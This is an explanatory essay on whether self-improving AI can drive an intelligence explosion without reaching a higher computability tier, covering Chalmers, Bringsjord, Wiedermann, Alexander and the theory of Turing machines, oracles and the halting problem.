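# Whether AI can keep improving without becoming a more powerful type of machine

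## Intelligence explosions and the classes of computing machines

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which an artificial intelligence (AI) designs a more intelligent AI, which designs a still more intelligent one, and so on until machines are far more intelligent than any human. Writers on the subject disagree about whether a better AI must be a different type of machine, able to compute things its predecessor never could, or can be the same type of machine with a better program, more memory or faster chips. The difference matters because the theory of computation, the branch of mathematics that studies what machines can and cannot calculate, contains proofs that some types of machine are strictly more powerful than others, and that a machine cannot become a more powerful type just by rewriting its own program.

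A machine's *tier* is its place in a ranking by what machines can compute in principle, with no limit on time or memory. Its *capability level* is how well it performs tasks in practice, within the time, memory and data it has. If a phone from 2010 plays chess against a current phone, the current phone will win nearly every game. But the two phones belong to the same tier, because chess is finite and the old phone could play perfectly if it had unlimited time and memory to work through every possible continuation. When people call one computer better than another, they usually mean that it has a higher capability level.

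### The argument for an explosion

The statistician I. J. Good gave the original argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed every human at all intellectual activities would also be better at designing machines. It could then design even better machines, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

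The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, recast this reasoning as numbered premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to choose a premise to reject. He uses three labels. AI is artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

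1. There will be AI, before long, absent defeaters (the *equivalence* premise).
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+, soon after, absent defeaters (the *extension* premise).
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++, soon after, absent defeaters (the *amplification* premise).
4. So there will be AI++, before too long, absent defeaters.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a lack of interest or a deliberate ban. Chalmers keeps this definition narrow because the conclusion would be close to trivial if a defeater were anything that prevented superintelligence.

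He offers two arguments for the equivalence premise. The first is that the brain appears to be a machine, a system of parts that obey laws, and that people will in time be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce roughly how humans behave. (He measures intelligence by behaviour alone here, so he can set aside whether the simulation would be conscious.) The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have some, should be able to produce it faster.

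The extension premise depends on how the first AI is made. Chalmers calls a method *extendible* if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Having children reliably produces human-level intelligence, but it isn't extendible. Brain simulation isn't extendible on its own either, since copying a brain more accurately doesn't make it more intelligent. Ordinary programming, machine learning and artificial evolution look extendible, and he thinks at least one of them would either produce AI directly or follow soon after another method had done so.

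The amplification premise draws on Good's reasoning. Let AI₁ be the first AI+, AI₀ its creator, and δ the difference in intelligence between them. Suppose that each system AIₙ can create a successor AIₙ₊₁ that is more intelligent by at least δ. After n steps the total gain is at least nδ, which passes any fixed target if n is large enough. The argument depends on what Chalmers calls the *proportionality thesis*, the claim that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

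He accepts that the thesis may fail. Intelligence may have an upper limit, more intelligent systems may not be better designers, or returns may diminish. If every generation is 10 percent more intelligent than the last, 49 generations multiply intelligence by more than a hundred. But if the gains halve each time, from 10 percent to 5 percent to 2.5 percent and so on, the total improvement is about 21 percent, even over infinitely many generations.

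None of the four lines of Chalmers's argument mentions a tier. Chalmers does not require AI to be a computational system in the usual sense. If the brain relies on a physical process that no ordinary computer can reproduce, he says, engineers might build that process into an artificial system. He also does not need a single quantity called intelligence. His argument works for any capacity, such as programming ability, if increases in it bring proportionate increases in the ability to create systems with more of it. People judge programming ability by results, so it belongs with capability level rather than tier. The match is not exact, because Chalmers does not count extra speed as extra intelligence, whereas a faster machine does have a higher capability level. Someone might still think that tiers constrain the argument, and understanding why requires knowing what the tiers are.

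### From finite automata to Turing machines

A finite automaton is about the simplest kind of computing machine. It has a fixed number of internal states and no other memory. It reads symbols one at a time, and its current state and the symbol it just read determine its next state. The controller of a turnstile is a finite automaton with two states, locked and unlocked.

A finite-state machine cannot check whether the brackets in an arbitrarily long formula balance. Suppose a machine has 100 states and reads a series of opening brackets. There are 101 possible counts from 0 to 100, so at least two of them, say 7 and 52, must leave the machine in the same state. If 7 closing brackets follow, it therefore gives the same answer in both cases, although only the first formula balances. Adding states raises the number of opening brackets the machine can keep track of, but there is always a limit.

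The mathematician Alan Turing described a machine without this limit in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936). A Turing machine also has finitely many states, but it works on an endless tape of squares, each of which is blank or holds one symbol. The machine scans one square at a time. Its state and the scanned symbol determine whether it writes or erases a symbol, moves one square left or right, and changes state. Turing's first example prints 0 and 1 alternately forever, using four states. In the first it prints 0 and moves right, in the second it just moves right, in the third it prints 1 and moves right, and in the fourth it moves right and returns to the first. This leaves a blank square after each digit, and his more complicated machines use such squares for rough notes.

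Turing's argument that such a simple machine can carry out any computation starts with a person calculating on squared paper. (In 1936, a "computer" was a person who did calculations for a living.) This person can distinguish only finitely many symbols, has only finitely many relevant states of mind, and can take in only a few squares at a glance. A person can't tell at a glance, for example, whether two long rows of nines are the same length. The work can be broken into steps small enough for a Turing machine to carry out each one.

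Turing then showed that a single machine, called a *universal* machine, can do the work of any Turing machine. Any Turing machine's table of instructions can be written as a string of letters, which can then be converted to a whole number. For example, the machine that alternates 0 and 1 becomes a 47-digit number. A universal machine reads such a description from its tape and produces the same output as the machine described. Modern computers work on this principle. If an AI is a program on a universal machine, replacing it with a better program changes what is on the tape but not the type of machine.

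The claim that Turing machines can perform all computation of this sort is the Church–Turing thesis, named after Turing and the logician Alonzo Church, who reached an equivalent claim independently. More precisely, the thesis is that a Turing machine can carry out every *effective* method. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* gives four conditions for an effective method: it consists of finitely many exact instructions, it produces its result in finitely many steps, a person could carry it out with paper and pencil, and doing so takes no insight or ingenuity. The thesis is not a theorem, because "effective" is an informal notion, but the evidence for it is strong. Logicians have tried to define effective calculation in many ways, and every definition has picked out the same functions.

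The thesis is narrower than readers often assume. Turing proved that a universal machine can do whatever any Turing machine can do, but not that it can do whatever any physical machine could do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats it as an open empirical question whether nature contains processes that a universal machine can't carry out.

A *Turing-level* machine can compute exactly what Turing machines can, and a *super-Turing* machine can compute something no Turing machine can. The labels M2 and M3 for these tiers come from the debate over Bringsjord's argument that Turing-level machines cannot start an intelligence explosion. Chalmers replied in *The Singularity: A Reply* that improvement can stay within one tier. Strictly speaking, a real laptop is a finite automaton with an enormous number of states, because its memory is limited. Computer scientists treat it as Turing-level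 because the limit comes from the size of its memory, not its design. A definition of tier that ignores memory limits must also treat it as Turing-level.

### The halting problem

Some programs finish and others run for ever. The halting problem is to decide, for every program and every input, which will happen. Running the program and waiting is not enough, because a program that has not stopped after a billion steps may stop at the next one. For example, a program could check the even numbers above 2 in order and stop when it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Nobody knows whether this program would ever stop. Finding out would settle Goldbach's conjecture, which has been open since the eighteenth century.

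No program solves the halting problem. Suppose one did, and call it H. We could then use H to write another program, Q, that takes the text of any program P as input and checks whether P would halt if given its own text. If H outputs yes, Q loops forever. If H outputs no, Q halts. Now run Q on its own text. If Q halts, H must have predicted that it would not. If Q runs forever, H must have predicted that it would halt. H is wrong in both cases, so it cannot exist.

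The proof rules out any single method that works for every case, but many particular cases are still easy. Hamkins and Nenu (2024) point out in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* that someone watching a program run can eventually recognise that it has halted or that it has entered an exactly repeating loop. The difficult cases are programs that run for ever without repeating themselves, as the Goldbach program does if the conjecture is true.

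Hamkins and Nenu also correct the usual history. Textbooks credit Turing's 1936 paper with the proof that the halting problem is unsolvable, but the word "halt" does not appear there, and his machines are meant to run forever. The familiar proof is in a 1952 book by the logician Stephen Kleene, and the name "halting problem" first appeared in print in a 1958 book by Martin Davis. Turing proved that no general method can determine whether a machine will keep producing digits forever, or whether it will ever print a given symbol. The second problem is essentially the halting problem, and the first is harder than that, in a sense that depends on oracles.

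### Oracles and the ranking without a top

An oracle is an imaginary attachment to a computer that gives the correct answer, in one step, to any question of one fixed kind. Turing introduced the idea in 1939. Logicians use it to study what a machine could compute if it were given those answers, without implying that anyone could build an oracle.

An oracle that only answers questions a Turing machine could work out for itself saves time but does not move the machine to a higher tier. An oracle with a finite list of answers does not change the tier either, because a programmer could copy the list into the program. A machine with a *halting oracle*, which answers every halting question about ordinary programs, belongs to a strictly higher tier because it can do everything a Turing machine can and also decide whether any ordinary program halts, which no Turing machine can do.

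A machine with a halting oracle has a halting problem of its own. Programs that consult the oracle can also stop or run for ever, and no such program can decide which of them do. The proof is the one above, with H and Q now allowed to consult the oracle, because it only requires that Q can use H as a part. A second oracle, which answers halting questions about machines with the first, gives a third tier, with its own halting problem that no machine in that tier can solve. This construction can be repeated without end, so the ranking has no top. Hamkins and Nenu show that Turing's problem about endless digits is exactly as hard as the halting problem for machines that already have a halting oracle.

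In standard notation, if A is the set of answers that an oracle supplies, then D ≤ᴛ A means that a machine with access to A can decide every question in the set D. The tier that belongs to A is the class

C(A) = {D : D ≤ᴛ A}.

The halting problem for machines with access to A is written A′, and the general form of the proof shows that A′ never belongs to C(A).

*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (Lu, 2026) uses this notation to show what happens when an agent rewrites itself. The agent is taken to include everything that can change: its problem-solving programs, its stored data, the procedure that trains it, and the procedure that decides how to improve it. If the agent makes each change by computing with access to A, every complete decision procedure it ends up with is still in C(A), even when the improving procedure has itself been improved. Training on a finite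 body of data does not take the agent outside C(A), for the same reason that a finite oracle adds nothing. The mathematics is mostly classical, as Lu acknowledges, but it makes precise the sense in which a program cannot move itself into a higher tier by revising itself.

The same theorem does not limit capability level, because C(A) ignores running time and memory and records only that a solution exists, not that the agent has found it. In one of Lu's examples, a learner has to discover a hidden yes-or-no rule that covers every whole number. The rule depends only on the number's last three binary digits and has a simple form that the learner knows in advance. A teacher who knows the rule answers questions about particular numbers. Asking about 3, 5 and 6 can leave two possible rules, but asking about 1, 2 and 4 identifies the right one, and from then on the learner answers correctly for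 every whole number without the teacher. The learner goes from guessing to perfect accuracy on the task while staying in the same tier.

Computability is only one way to rank machines. Others in the debate rank them by the strength of what they can prove, the complexity of their programs, their running time or their architecture.

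## Bringsjord's argument that Turing-level machines cannot start an intelligence explosion

Selmer Bringsjord, a logician and AI researcher at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, thinks that the tiers of computing machines rule out an intelligence explosion. He made the case in *Belief in The Singularity is Logically Brittle*, dated 2012 in his RAIR Lab's *Publication List*. ("The singularity" is another name for the explosion and its outcome.) The paper was one of 26 commentaries on Chalmers's argument in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*. Chalmers counted about seven of the commentators as wholehearted sceptics, and named Bringsjord as one of only three sceptics who engaged with his premises in detail.

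### The main argument

This version of Bringsjord's reasoning follows the brief restatement in Chalmers's reply. M2 stands for the Turing-level tier and M3 for the super-Turing tier.

1. AI will be an M2 system.
2. AI++ would have to be an M3 system.
3. No M2 system can create an M3 system.
4. So a series of machines that starts with AI can never reach AI++.
5. So at least one premise of Chalmers's argument is false.

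Line 4 follows by going through the generations in order. The first AI is at M2, so the machine it creates is also at M2, and so is every later generation. Chalmers's argument requires each generation to gain at least some fixed amount of intelligence, δ. If intelligence depends only on tier, each generation gains none.

Line 5 follows because Chalmers's argument is valid, so if AI++ never comes, one of his premises must be false. Bringsjord doesn't have to say which. If AI+ would already need M3, the extension premise fails, because AI could not produce AI+. If only AI++ would need M3, the amplification premise fails. Chalmers also can't treat the limit as a defeater, because a defeater would only stop the machines from using a capacity they have, and on Bringsjord's view they never had the capacity to create AI++.

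### Why no program can write its way to M3

The claim that M2 cannot create M3 can be proved, at least when "create" means "write a program for". Suppose that an ordinary program B prints the text of another program D and then stops. Suppose also that D correctly decides whether any given program halts.

We could then write another program, E, which works as follows:

1. E takes a halting question as its input.
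2. E runs B until B has printed D.
3. E runs D on the question and gives D's answer as its own.

Both B and D are texts that a universal machine can run, so E is an ordinary program too. But E would answer every halting question correctly, which no ordinary program can do. So B cannot print a program that decides halting, however capable B is.

The proof could have stopped at D, since D is already an ordinary program, but E also covers more complicated cases. B might design a better designer, which designs a better one still, with D appearing only after a million generations. E can run the whole series. Or the final machine might keep using earlier machines while it works, in which case E runs them all together. As long as every step is computable, one program can carry out the entire process, so the process can't do anything that this program can't.

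This doesn't stop the machines from improving, even at the halting problem. Let the machine Mₙ run any program it is given for n steps. If the program has stopped by then, Mₙ answers "it stops", and otherwise it answers "it runs for ever". M₁₀₀₁ corrects every mistake that M₁₀₀₀ makes about programs that stop at step 1,001 and makes no new mistakes, and the series continues to improve in this way for ever. For any program, every machine after some point in the series gives the right answer. But each Mₙ is wrong about every program that stops after step n, so no machine in the series decides halting, and they all stay at M2.

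The proof also depends on E being able to run everything. Chalmers points out that computability theory rules out such creation only when a machine is limited to its own internal resources and digital inputs and outputs. Suppose that nature contains a process that no Turing machine can simulate. An M2 machine might then send commands to robot arms that assemble a device using this process. The device would be at M3 even though every command was computable. E could reproduce the commands but not the device, so the proof would no longer apply. The halting theorem doesn't settle whether such a process exists, because that depends on physics.

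### The argument that AI cannot reach human level

In his other argument, Bringsjord rejects the equivalence premise, the claim that there will be AI at all. He holds that humans are at M3 and AI can only be at M2. He concludes that AI will never reach human level, so an explosion that has to start from human-level AI will never begin.

If humans are at M3, there is some problem that they can solve in every case and that no M2 machine can. An M2 machine might still beat humans at everything else. The gap would not show up in any finite set of answers, because it lies in the human's ability to keep solving new cases without limit. Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour, so such a machine might well count as AI in his sense. Bringsjord needs a stricter standard, under which a machine must be able to compute everything that humans can compute in principle.

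The assumption that humans are at M3 would also support the main argument by giving a reason to believe that AI++ needs M3. If humans are at M3, and greater intelligence means being able to compute more, then a system far more intelligent than humans must be at least at M3. This reason no longer applies if humans are at M2, and Chalmers replies that M2 machines may be able to become much more intelligent than humans.

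But the same assumption makes it harder to see why AI must stay at M2. If some natural process takes human brains beyond the Turing level, engineers might, as Chalmers says, build the same process into an artificial system. Bringsjord answers with a further premise, that the resources humans have for creating AI are only at M2. Chalmers says that Bringsjord gives no argument for it. The premise is consistent with human brains being beyond the Turing level, since people can have an ability long before they can build a machine that has it. But Bringsjord needs the premise to hold permanently, and people's inability to build such a machine so far doesn't show that they never will.

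Chalmers also says the commentary contains no argument that humans are at M3. Bringsjord has argued for this elsewhere, partly from Gödel's theorems about the limits of proof, but Chalmers rejects his reasoning.

### Belief in the singularity as a kind of faith

Bringsjord wrote a companion paper with Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello, *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic*, for Eden, Moor and colleagues' collection *Singularity Hypotheses* (2012). Fideism is believing something on faith, with little or no evidence. They argue that nobody has good enough grounds to believe that machines vastly more intelligent than humans will arrive within a century, though they do not claim that this belief is false.

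They classify the singularity as an event that is weighty, unseen and temporally removed, meaning that it would change how rational people think and act, involves beings that nobody has observed, and lies outside the recent past and the immediate future. Their standard examples are Christian miracles, such as the Resurrection. The comparison concerns the kind of support such a belief needs, and they say explicitly that they are not calling the singularity supernatural.

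To measure support they borrow a nine-point scale from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm. In the middle are *counterbalanced* claims, on which a rational person would not bet either way. Above these come claims that are probable, then beyond reasonable doubt, then evident (there is a coffee cup in front of me), and finally certain (1 = 1). The authors then allow three ways of believing in a weighty, unseen and distant event:

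- A *rationalist* has a valid deductive argument for it. Strong rationalists want every premise to be certain, moderate ones want every premise to be evident, and weak ones are satisfied if every premise is probable.
- An *empiricist* relies on direct perception of the event or of the beings involved.
- A *fideist* believes in it although every argument for it has at least one premise that is counterbalanced or worse.

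Bringsjord and his coauthors test Chalmers's argument against this scale because it is the best case for the singularity they know of. They name the creator in each premise: humans create AI, AI creates AI+, and AI+ creates AI++. They accept that the argument is valid, so its conclusion depends on the strength of its premises. Chalmers argues for superintelligence within centuries, a range they set aside as too long to count as the foreseeable future. They only partly acknowledge this mismatch, which means someone could accept Chalmers's whole argument and still have no opinion about the next hundred years.

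#### The infinite-time scenario

They first show that the equivalence premise is not certain, using the infinite-time Turing machine, a mathematical model that Hamkins and Lewis explored in 2000. Unlike an ordinary Turing machine, it can continue after infinitely many steps, because its rules specify what state it is in at that point and how it carries on. It can therefore settle any halting question about ordinary programs. It simulates the program, makes a mark if the program stops, and checks for the mark after infinitely many steps.

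The argument assumes that humans process information the way infinite-time Turing machines do, that AI works at the Turing level, and that the process by which humans create AI is itself Turing-computable, so humans can't pass their extra power on to what they build. Bringsjord, Bringsjord and Bello leave the rest of the proof to the reader. Humans would be able to solve the halting problem for Turing machines and AI would not, so AI would never reach human level.

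The scenario's assumptions are consistent with one another, so even if the scenario is false, the axioms of logic and mathematics can't prove that AI will reach human level, and the premise is not certain. This result is correct but weak. The same method shows that nobody can be certain the sun will rise tomorrow, because a story in which the Earth stops turning doesn't contradict set theory either. In a comment that Eden and colleagues printed after the chapter, the novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge objects that pure rationalism is of little use outside mathematics.

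The authors draw a stronger conclusion from the same scenario, that none of the three premises is beyond reasonable doubt, because it is reasonable to suspect that human minds exceed the Turing level. They compare this standard to the one used in American murder trials. But a jury needs some reason to take a story of the defendant's innocence seriously before it acquits, not just a story that is consistent. The authors' reason is Bringsjord's earlier work, including *Superminds* (2003), which he wrote with Michael Zenzen. So the scenario casts serious doubt on the premise only if there is a serious case that humans are at M3.

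#### The evidence of 2012

The authors also say the premise isn't evident, because nothing that people can observe suggests that human-level AI is on its way. A sharp toddler, they say, uses natural language far better than any machine. And no machine in 2012 could take a mathematical specification of a function on the whole numbers and write a program to compute it, even for functions as simple as those in an introductory programming class.

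Both examples are out of date. Language models now hold long conversations and routinely write programs of that difficulty. This matters by the authors' own standards, since they treated observations of what machines can do as relevant evidence. It doesn't make the premise evident, because human intelligence includes more than fluent conversation and beginners' programming, but an empiricist in 2012 had much less evidence for it.

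That leaves the weak rationalist, who says only that each premise is probable. The authors first appeal to history. By their account, AI began over two thousand years ago with Aristotle's work on logic and had still not produced a machine that could program as well as a mediocre novice. They concede this "isn't much of an argument" and offer another.

#### What would the difference be?

People who think AI+ will probably arrive believe that some future machine will be more intelligent than humans. Bringsjord and his co-authors argue that if these people know this, they must also know what the difference in intelligence consists of. The co-authors report that they "scoured the writings" of the singularity's supporters for such an account and found none.

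Chalmers agrees that faster processing is not in itself greater intelligence, so they argue that his side must state the difference in terms of the functions that each class of machine can compute.

Bringsjord and his co-authors anticipate counterexamples. A machine might play better chess than any human, get further with problems that take impractically long to solve, or score higher on every intelligence test. They reply that such a machine would only be faster. An algorithm for perfect chess already exists, they say, so if aliens landed and turned out to run it on very fast hardware, "we really wouldn't be that impressed". They also predict that computers will soon be able to coordinate the driving of every vehicle on Earth, but say people would regard these computers as fast processors doing something rather trivial. In a footnote, they imagine machines that read everyone's email and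 prevent crimes before they happen, which they think may well come about but would involve "no fundamentally new functionality".

It is reasonable to ask what superhuman intelligence would be, and the authors are right that examples of speed don't answer the question. But a person can know that a difference exists without knowing what it is. A chess club can rank its members by their results, and predict quite accurately who will beat whom, without any theory of what the stronger players do differently.

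The demand for a difference in computable functions has a bigger problem, because there is no such difference between the classes of humans and AI+ if both are at M2. Supporters of the singularity could meet the demand only by saying that AI+ is at M3. They would then have to accept that greater intelligence means a higher tier, which is the assumption behind the claim that AI++ needs M3. The paper doesn't argue for that assumption separately.

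The chapter concludes that believers in the singularity are fideists whether or not the singularity comes, just as a religious person might have faith in something true. An earlier abstract of *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic*, by Bringsjord and Bringsjord, was blunter. It concluded that the belief was either a religious view "of the lowest order" or not one to take seriously, and that the toddler's superiority counted as evidence against it.

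### The 2022 interview

Bringsjord made a stronger claim ten years later. In an interview with Mind Matters News, *What AI Machines Won't Be Able to Achieve* (2022), he called the singularity "a mathematical impossibility". In his informal version of the theorem, computability theory sets ceilings on what whole classes of machines can do. If a machine under one of these ceilings could build a machine above it, and the results counted as its own, there would be no ceiling. This is right for programs, and program E makes the argument explicit.

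With higher tiers ruled out, Bringsjord said, supporters of the singularity can appeal only to speed. He thinks speed has little to do with intelligence, since nobody would think less of Aristotle if one of his ideas had taken a month, and working faster did not make Picasso a better painter than Rembrandt.

A machine can also improve without a higher tier or a faster processor, as the learner in Lu's example did by asking well-chosen questions. Bringsjord makes a similar point earlier in the interview when he says that building fast hardware is easier than working out what process to run on it, and he accuses people who predict AI from hardware trends of a "hardware fetish". If a machine were better than its makers at finding such processes, it could improve its successors in the way he considers difficult and important, while it and all its successors remained at M2.

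Bringsjord also repeated his view that human thought is not entirely algorithmic, with mathematics as his main example. Mathematicians reason about infinite sets, while an algorithm has to be finite, so he doesn't see how an algorithm could capture what they do. But the proofs mathematicians write about infinite sets are finite too, and a program can check them line by line. To show that humans exceed M2, he would need a further argument about how they find the proofs or choose the axioms.

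His practical examples have dated even faster than those of 2012. He said that a machine could not turn one sentence into a coherent 500-word story, except perhaps by plagiarism. He also said there was "no chance" of a machine solving and explaining a new puzzle like this one: Ryan has three apples and Jonathan has five, so how many more do they need to reach the seventh prime number? (The seventh prime is 17, so they need nine.) Language models now do both. This weakens his use of machines' failures as a sign that human and machine thought differ in type, but it doesn't affect the theorem, which would hold however good the models became.

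### Theorems and assumptions

Bringsjord's claim that the singularity is mathematically impossible relies partly on a theorem that a program can't reach a higher tier by writing code. To conclude that AI++ is impossible, he also has to assume that AI++ needs a higher tier and that an M2 machine has no physical way to reach one. The table gives the status of each step.

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
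| No ordinary program can write a program that decides halting | Theorem |
| No M2 machine can build an M3 machine by physical means | Assumption about physics |
| AI will be at M2 | True of programs on ordinary computers, an assumption about any other kind of AI |
| AI++ would have to be at M3 | Assumption about what intelligence is |
| Humans are at M3 | Disputed assumption |
| Humans can build AI only at M2 | Assumption, even if humans are at M3 |
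| If humans are at M3 and AI is at M2, AI can't match everything humans can compute | Follows from the definitions |
| Logic and mathematics alone don't prove that AI will reach human level | Correct, but equally true of almost any forecast |

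## Arguments from infinite hierarchies of minds and from limits on proof

Bringsjord ranks machines by what they can compute. Two other writers use different rankings to argue for limits on how far machines can surpass their makers. Jiří Wiedermann, a computer scientist at the Czech Academy of Sciences, ranks minds by how much they can draw on information that no program could generate. Samuel Allen Alexander, a mathematician at the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission, ranks them by how much mathematics they know.

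### Wiedermann's evolving machines

An ordinary Turing machine has all its input before it starts, and its program never changes. Wiedermann considers this a poor model of a mind. People and animals receive new input while they think, some of it caused by their own earlier actions, and evolution changes how their brains work over many generations.

In *Can Cognitive and Intelligent Systems Outperform Turing Machines?*, Wiedermann starts with systems whose design stays fixed. Under the laws of physics, a given amount of matter can have only finitely many distinguishable states, so he treats any such system as a finite automaton that reads an endless stream of inputs and produces an endless stream of outputs.

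To allow for evolution, Wiedermann lines up infinitely many of these automata. One handles the input up to some moment, then the next takes over. Each keeps some of the states of the one before, so information can pass along the series. No program has to generate the series or decide when each handover happens. A species might change because a volcano erupted, for example, and he sees no reason why such changes should follow an algorithm.

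The extra power comes from allowing a series of automata that no program could generate. Suppose we number all programs and give the nth automaton a correct list of which of the first n programs halt. Each list is finite, so someone who knew the answers could easily build any one of the automata. Together, the automata would answer the halting question for every program. No program could print out the whole series, because it would then solve the halting problem.

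Wiedermann and Jan van Leeuwen of Utrecht University proved that these evolving automata are exactly as powerful as interactive Turing machines with *advice*, a string of symbols given to the machine from outside. Advice can depend on the input's length but not its content, so it is more limited than an oracle's answer. Still, n symbols of advice are enough to determine whether any program of length n eventually stops. The advice is the program that runs longest among all the programs of length n that eventually stop. The machine runs it alongside the program being tested. If the advice program stops while the other is still running, the other will never stop.

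### Human intelligence and Σ₂

Longer advice lets a machine solve more problems, and Wiedermann uses this to define infinite hierarchies of minds. He prefers advice whose length grows polynomially with the length of the input, because exponentially growing advice could list the answer to every question of a given length. Like the ranking of oracles, these hierarchies have no top, and infinitely many levels lie above human intelligence.

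To say how high humans can be, Wiedermann turns to the arithmetical hierarchy, which sorts statements about whole numbers by how often they switch between "there is" and "for every". "This program stops" is a Σ₁ statement, because it says only that there is a step at which the program stops. A Σ₂ statement has the form

there is an x such that, for every y, P(x, y),

where P is something that a program can check. An example is "this program stops on only finitely many inputs". It says that there is a number x such that, for every input larger than x and every number of steps, the program is still running on that input after that many steps.

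Wiedermann proposes that human-level intelligence can't go beyond Σ₂. He and van Leeuwen designed a machine that shows what answering Σ₂ questions might look like. It never stops. Each of its states is red or green, and its answer is yes if it eventually stays green for ever. To find out whether a program stops on only finitely many inputs, the machine tries the program on more and more inputs for more and more steps. It flashes red each time the program stops on another input, and otherwise stays green. If the program stops on only finitely many inputs, there will be a last flash, but someone watching can never be sure which flash was the last. Wiedermann compares this to the way people go back and forth over a difficult question.

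The Σ₂ bound is a conjecture, and Wiedermann doesn't claim that people can answer every Σ₂ question. He supports the conjecture with mathematical models of never-ending computation and with the views of other theorists, such as the physicist Roger Penrose's Gödelian argument about human minds. He doesn't identify a problem that people can solve in every case but computers can't.

### Why more computing power doesn't help

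In his 2012 argument against superintelligence, Wiedermann says that running programs on faster and faster computers to see which ones stop can't settle halting questions. Among small Turing machines that use two symbols and start on a blank tape, one with five states runs for 47,176,870 steps before it stops, and one with six states runs for more than 10²⁸⁷⁹. As the number of states increases, the longest running time of the machines that stop grows faster than any function a program can compute. So the exponential growth in computing power that the futurist Ray Kurzweil expects won't keep up, and neither will any other growth that follows a computable rule.

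This is correct, but it applies below Σ₂ as well as above it. Faster hardware doesn't let a machine decide even the Σ₁ questions. If machines can nevertheless reach human level, which Wiedermann finds conceivable, the hierarchy doesn't prevent them from getting that far, and it is unclear why it would prevent them from going further.

Wiedermann would reply that artificial systems also interact and evolve, so they can receive the same sort of outside information as people. Bringsjord puts humans in a higher class than AI, but Wiedermann puts both under the same limit. By "superintelligence" he means the ability to solve problems that humans can't solve even in principle. He accepts that future machines will be much faster and more reliable than humans at solving the problems that humans can solve in principle. A machine that reliably proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove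 for centuries would not be superintelligent in his sense, although its capability level would be far above any human's.

### Could anyone build an evolving automaton?

After any finite number of generations, a lineage is a finite list of finite automata, which one ordinary program could contain. Only an infinite series can do more than a Turing machine. This is a stronger idealization than a Turing machine's infinite tape, although nobody can build that either. An engineer can bring a laptop closer to a Turing machine by adding blank memory, but bringing a lineage closer to Wiedermann's ideal requires adding correct answers to questions that no program can answer in general.

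Wiedermann's proof shows that the right advice exists but gives no method for obtaining it, and he acknowledges that nobody knows a realistic way to do so. Some natural processes, such as radioactive decay, almost certainly produce sequences that no program generates, but these random sequences don't provide the answers to halting questions.

In *Practical intractability*, Nayebi (2012) uses the name "Argument by Infinity" for the common objection that a proposed super-Turing machine can't be built if its design relies on an infinity. He also points out that the theory of oracles already describes computers that go online, because a laptop consults a server much as a Turing machine consults an oracle. The laptop stays at M2 if an ordinary program produces the server's answers.

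Wiedermann and van Leeuwen (2024) argue in *Large Language Models and the Extended Church-Turing Thesis* that a fixed language model is a finite automaton, and that an endless lineage of ever larger models is as powerful as an interactive Turing machine with advice. To show that a lineage can match any such machine, they build the necessary advice into each new model, so its designers would need to have the advice first. To show the reverse, they use a complete description of the next model as the advice. They call lineages "super-Turing" but say they don't mean that lineages can solve undecidable problems. They claim that no ordinary interactive machine, with its program fixed in advance, could simulate every lineage. That could be true because nobody can predict the upgrades, even if no model in the lineage can do anything that a Turing machine can't.

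### Measuring minds with ordinals

The agents in Alexander's argument are ordinary programs, and the argument requires no uncomputable information. He ranks the agents with *ordinals*, which are numbers that continue past the whole numbers. The ordinals start with 0, 1, 2 and so on, and the smallest one larger than every whole number is ω. It is followed by ω+1, ω+2 and eventually ω·2, which is larger than all of these, and the series continues without end.

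A decreasing sequence of ordinals can have any finite length, but it can't go on forever as an increasing one can. The first step down from ω lands on a whole number. If that number is a billion, at most a billion steps remain. The first step down from ω·2 lands on at most ω plus some whole number, so the sequence reaches ω or below after finitely many more steps, and then it must end for the same reason.

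Alexander wanted to describe programs that write programs, programs that write programs that write programs, and so on. To do this, he uses programs as names for ordinals. A program that stops without printing anything names 0. A program that prints only that program names 1, and a program that prints only the program for 1 names 2. A program that runs forever, printing the programs for 0, 1, 2 and so on, names ω. In general, a program is a *notation* if everything it prints is a notation, and it names the smallest ordinal larger than every ordinal named by the programs it prints.

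In *AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law*, Alexander (2020) uses notations for ordinals to score artificial general intelligences (AGIs), which he defines as machines that can attempt any reasonable, well-defined task. An AGI knows a fact if it would list that fact when told to spend eternity listing everything it knows. He assumes that an AGI knows every logical consequence of what it knows, and he calls it truthful if everything it knows is true. The score of an AGI X, written |X|, is the smallest ordinal larger than every ordinal for which X knows a notation. To know a notation, X must know that a program is a notation, not just be able to print the program.

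Alexander argues that this score reflects intelligence because finding a notation for a much larger ordinal requires noticing a pattern in the earlier ones and inventing a way to go beyond it. He admits that an AGI could be good at solving problems but bad at ordinals, and suggests that "mathematical-knowledge-level" might be a better name for what he measures.

### Why the parent outranks the child

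Suppose that X creates Y, both are truthful, and X knows Y's code and knows that Y is truthful. Alexander proves that |X| > |Y|:

1. X edits Y's code to make a program P that prints every notation Y would ever list. X doesn't need to run P.
2. X knows that Y is truthful, so X knows that everything P prints is a notation.
3. By definition, P is then a notation too, and X knows this.
4. P names the smallest ordinal larger than every ordinal Y knows a notation for, which is |Y|. Since X knows a notation for |Y|, X's own score must be larger.

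For example, if Y knows notations for all the whole numbers but for nothing larger, then |Y| = ω. P names ω, so |X| is at least ω+1.

If Y creates Z in the same way, then |Y| > |Z|, so the scores decrease with every generation. A sequence of ordinals can't decrease forever, so the line must end. Alexander compares this to the Knight–Darwin Law in biology, which says that there can't be an infinite line of organisms in which each is the only parent of the next.

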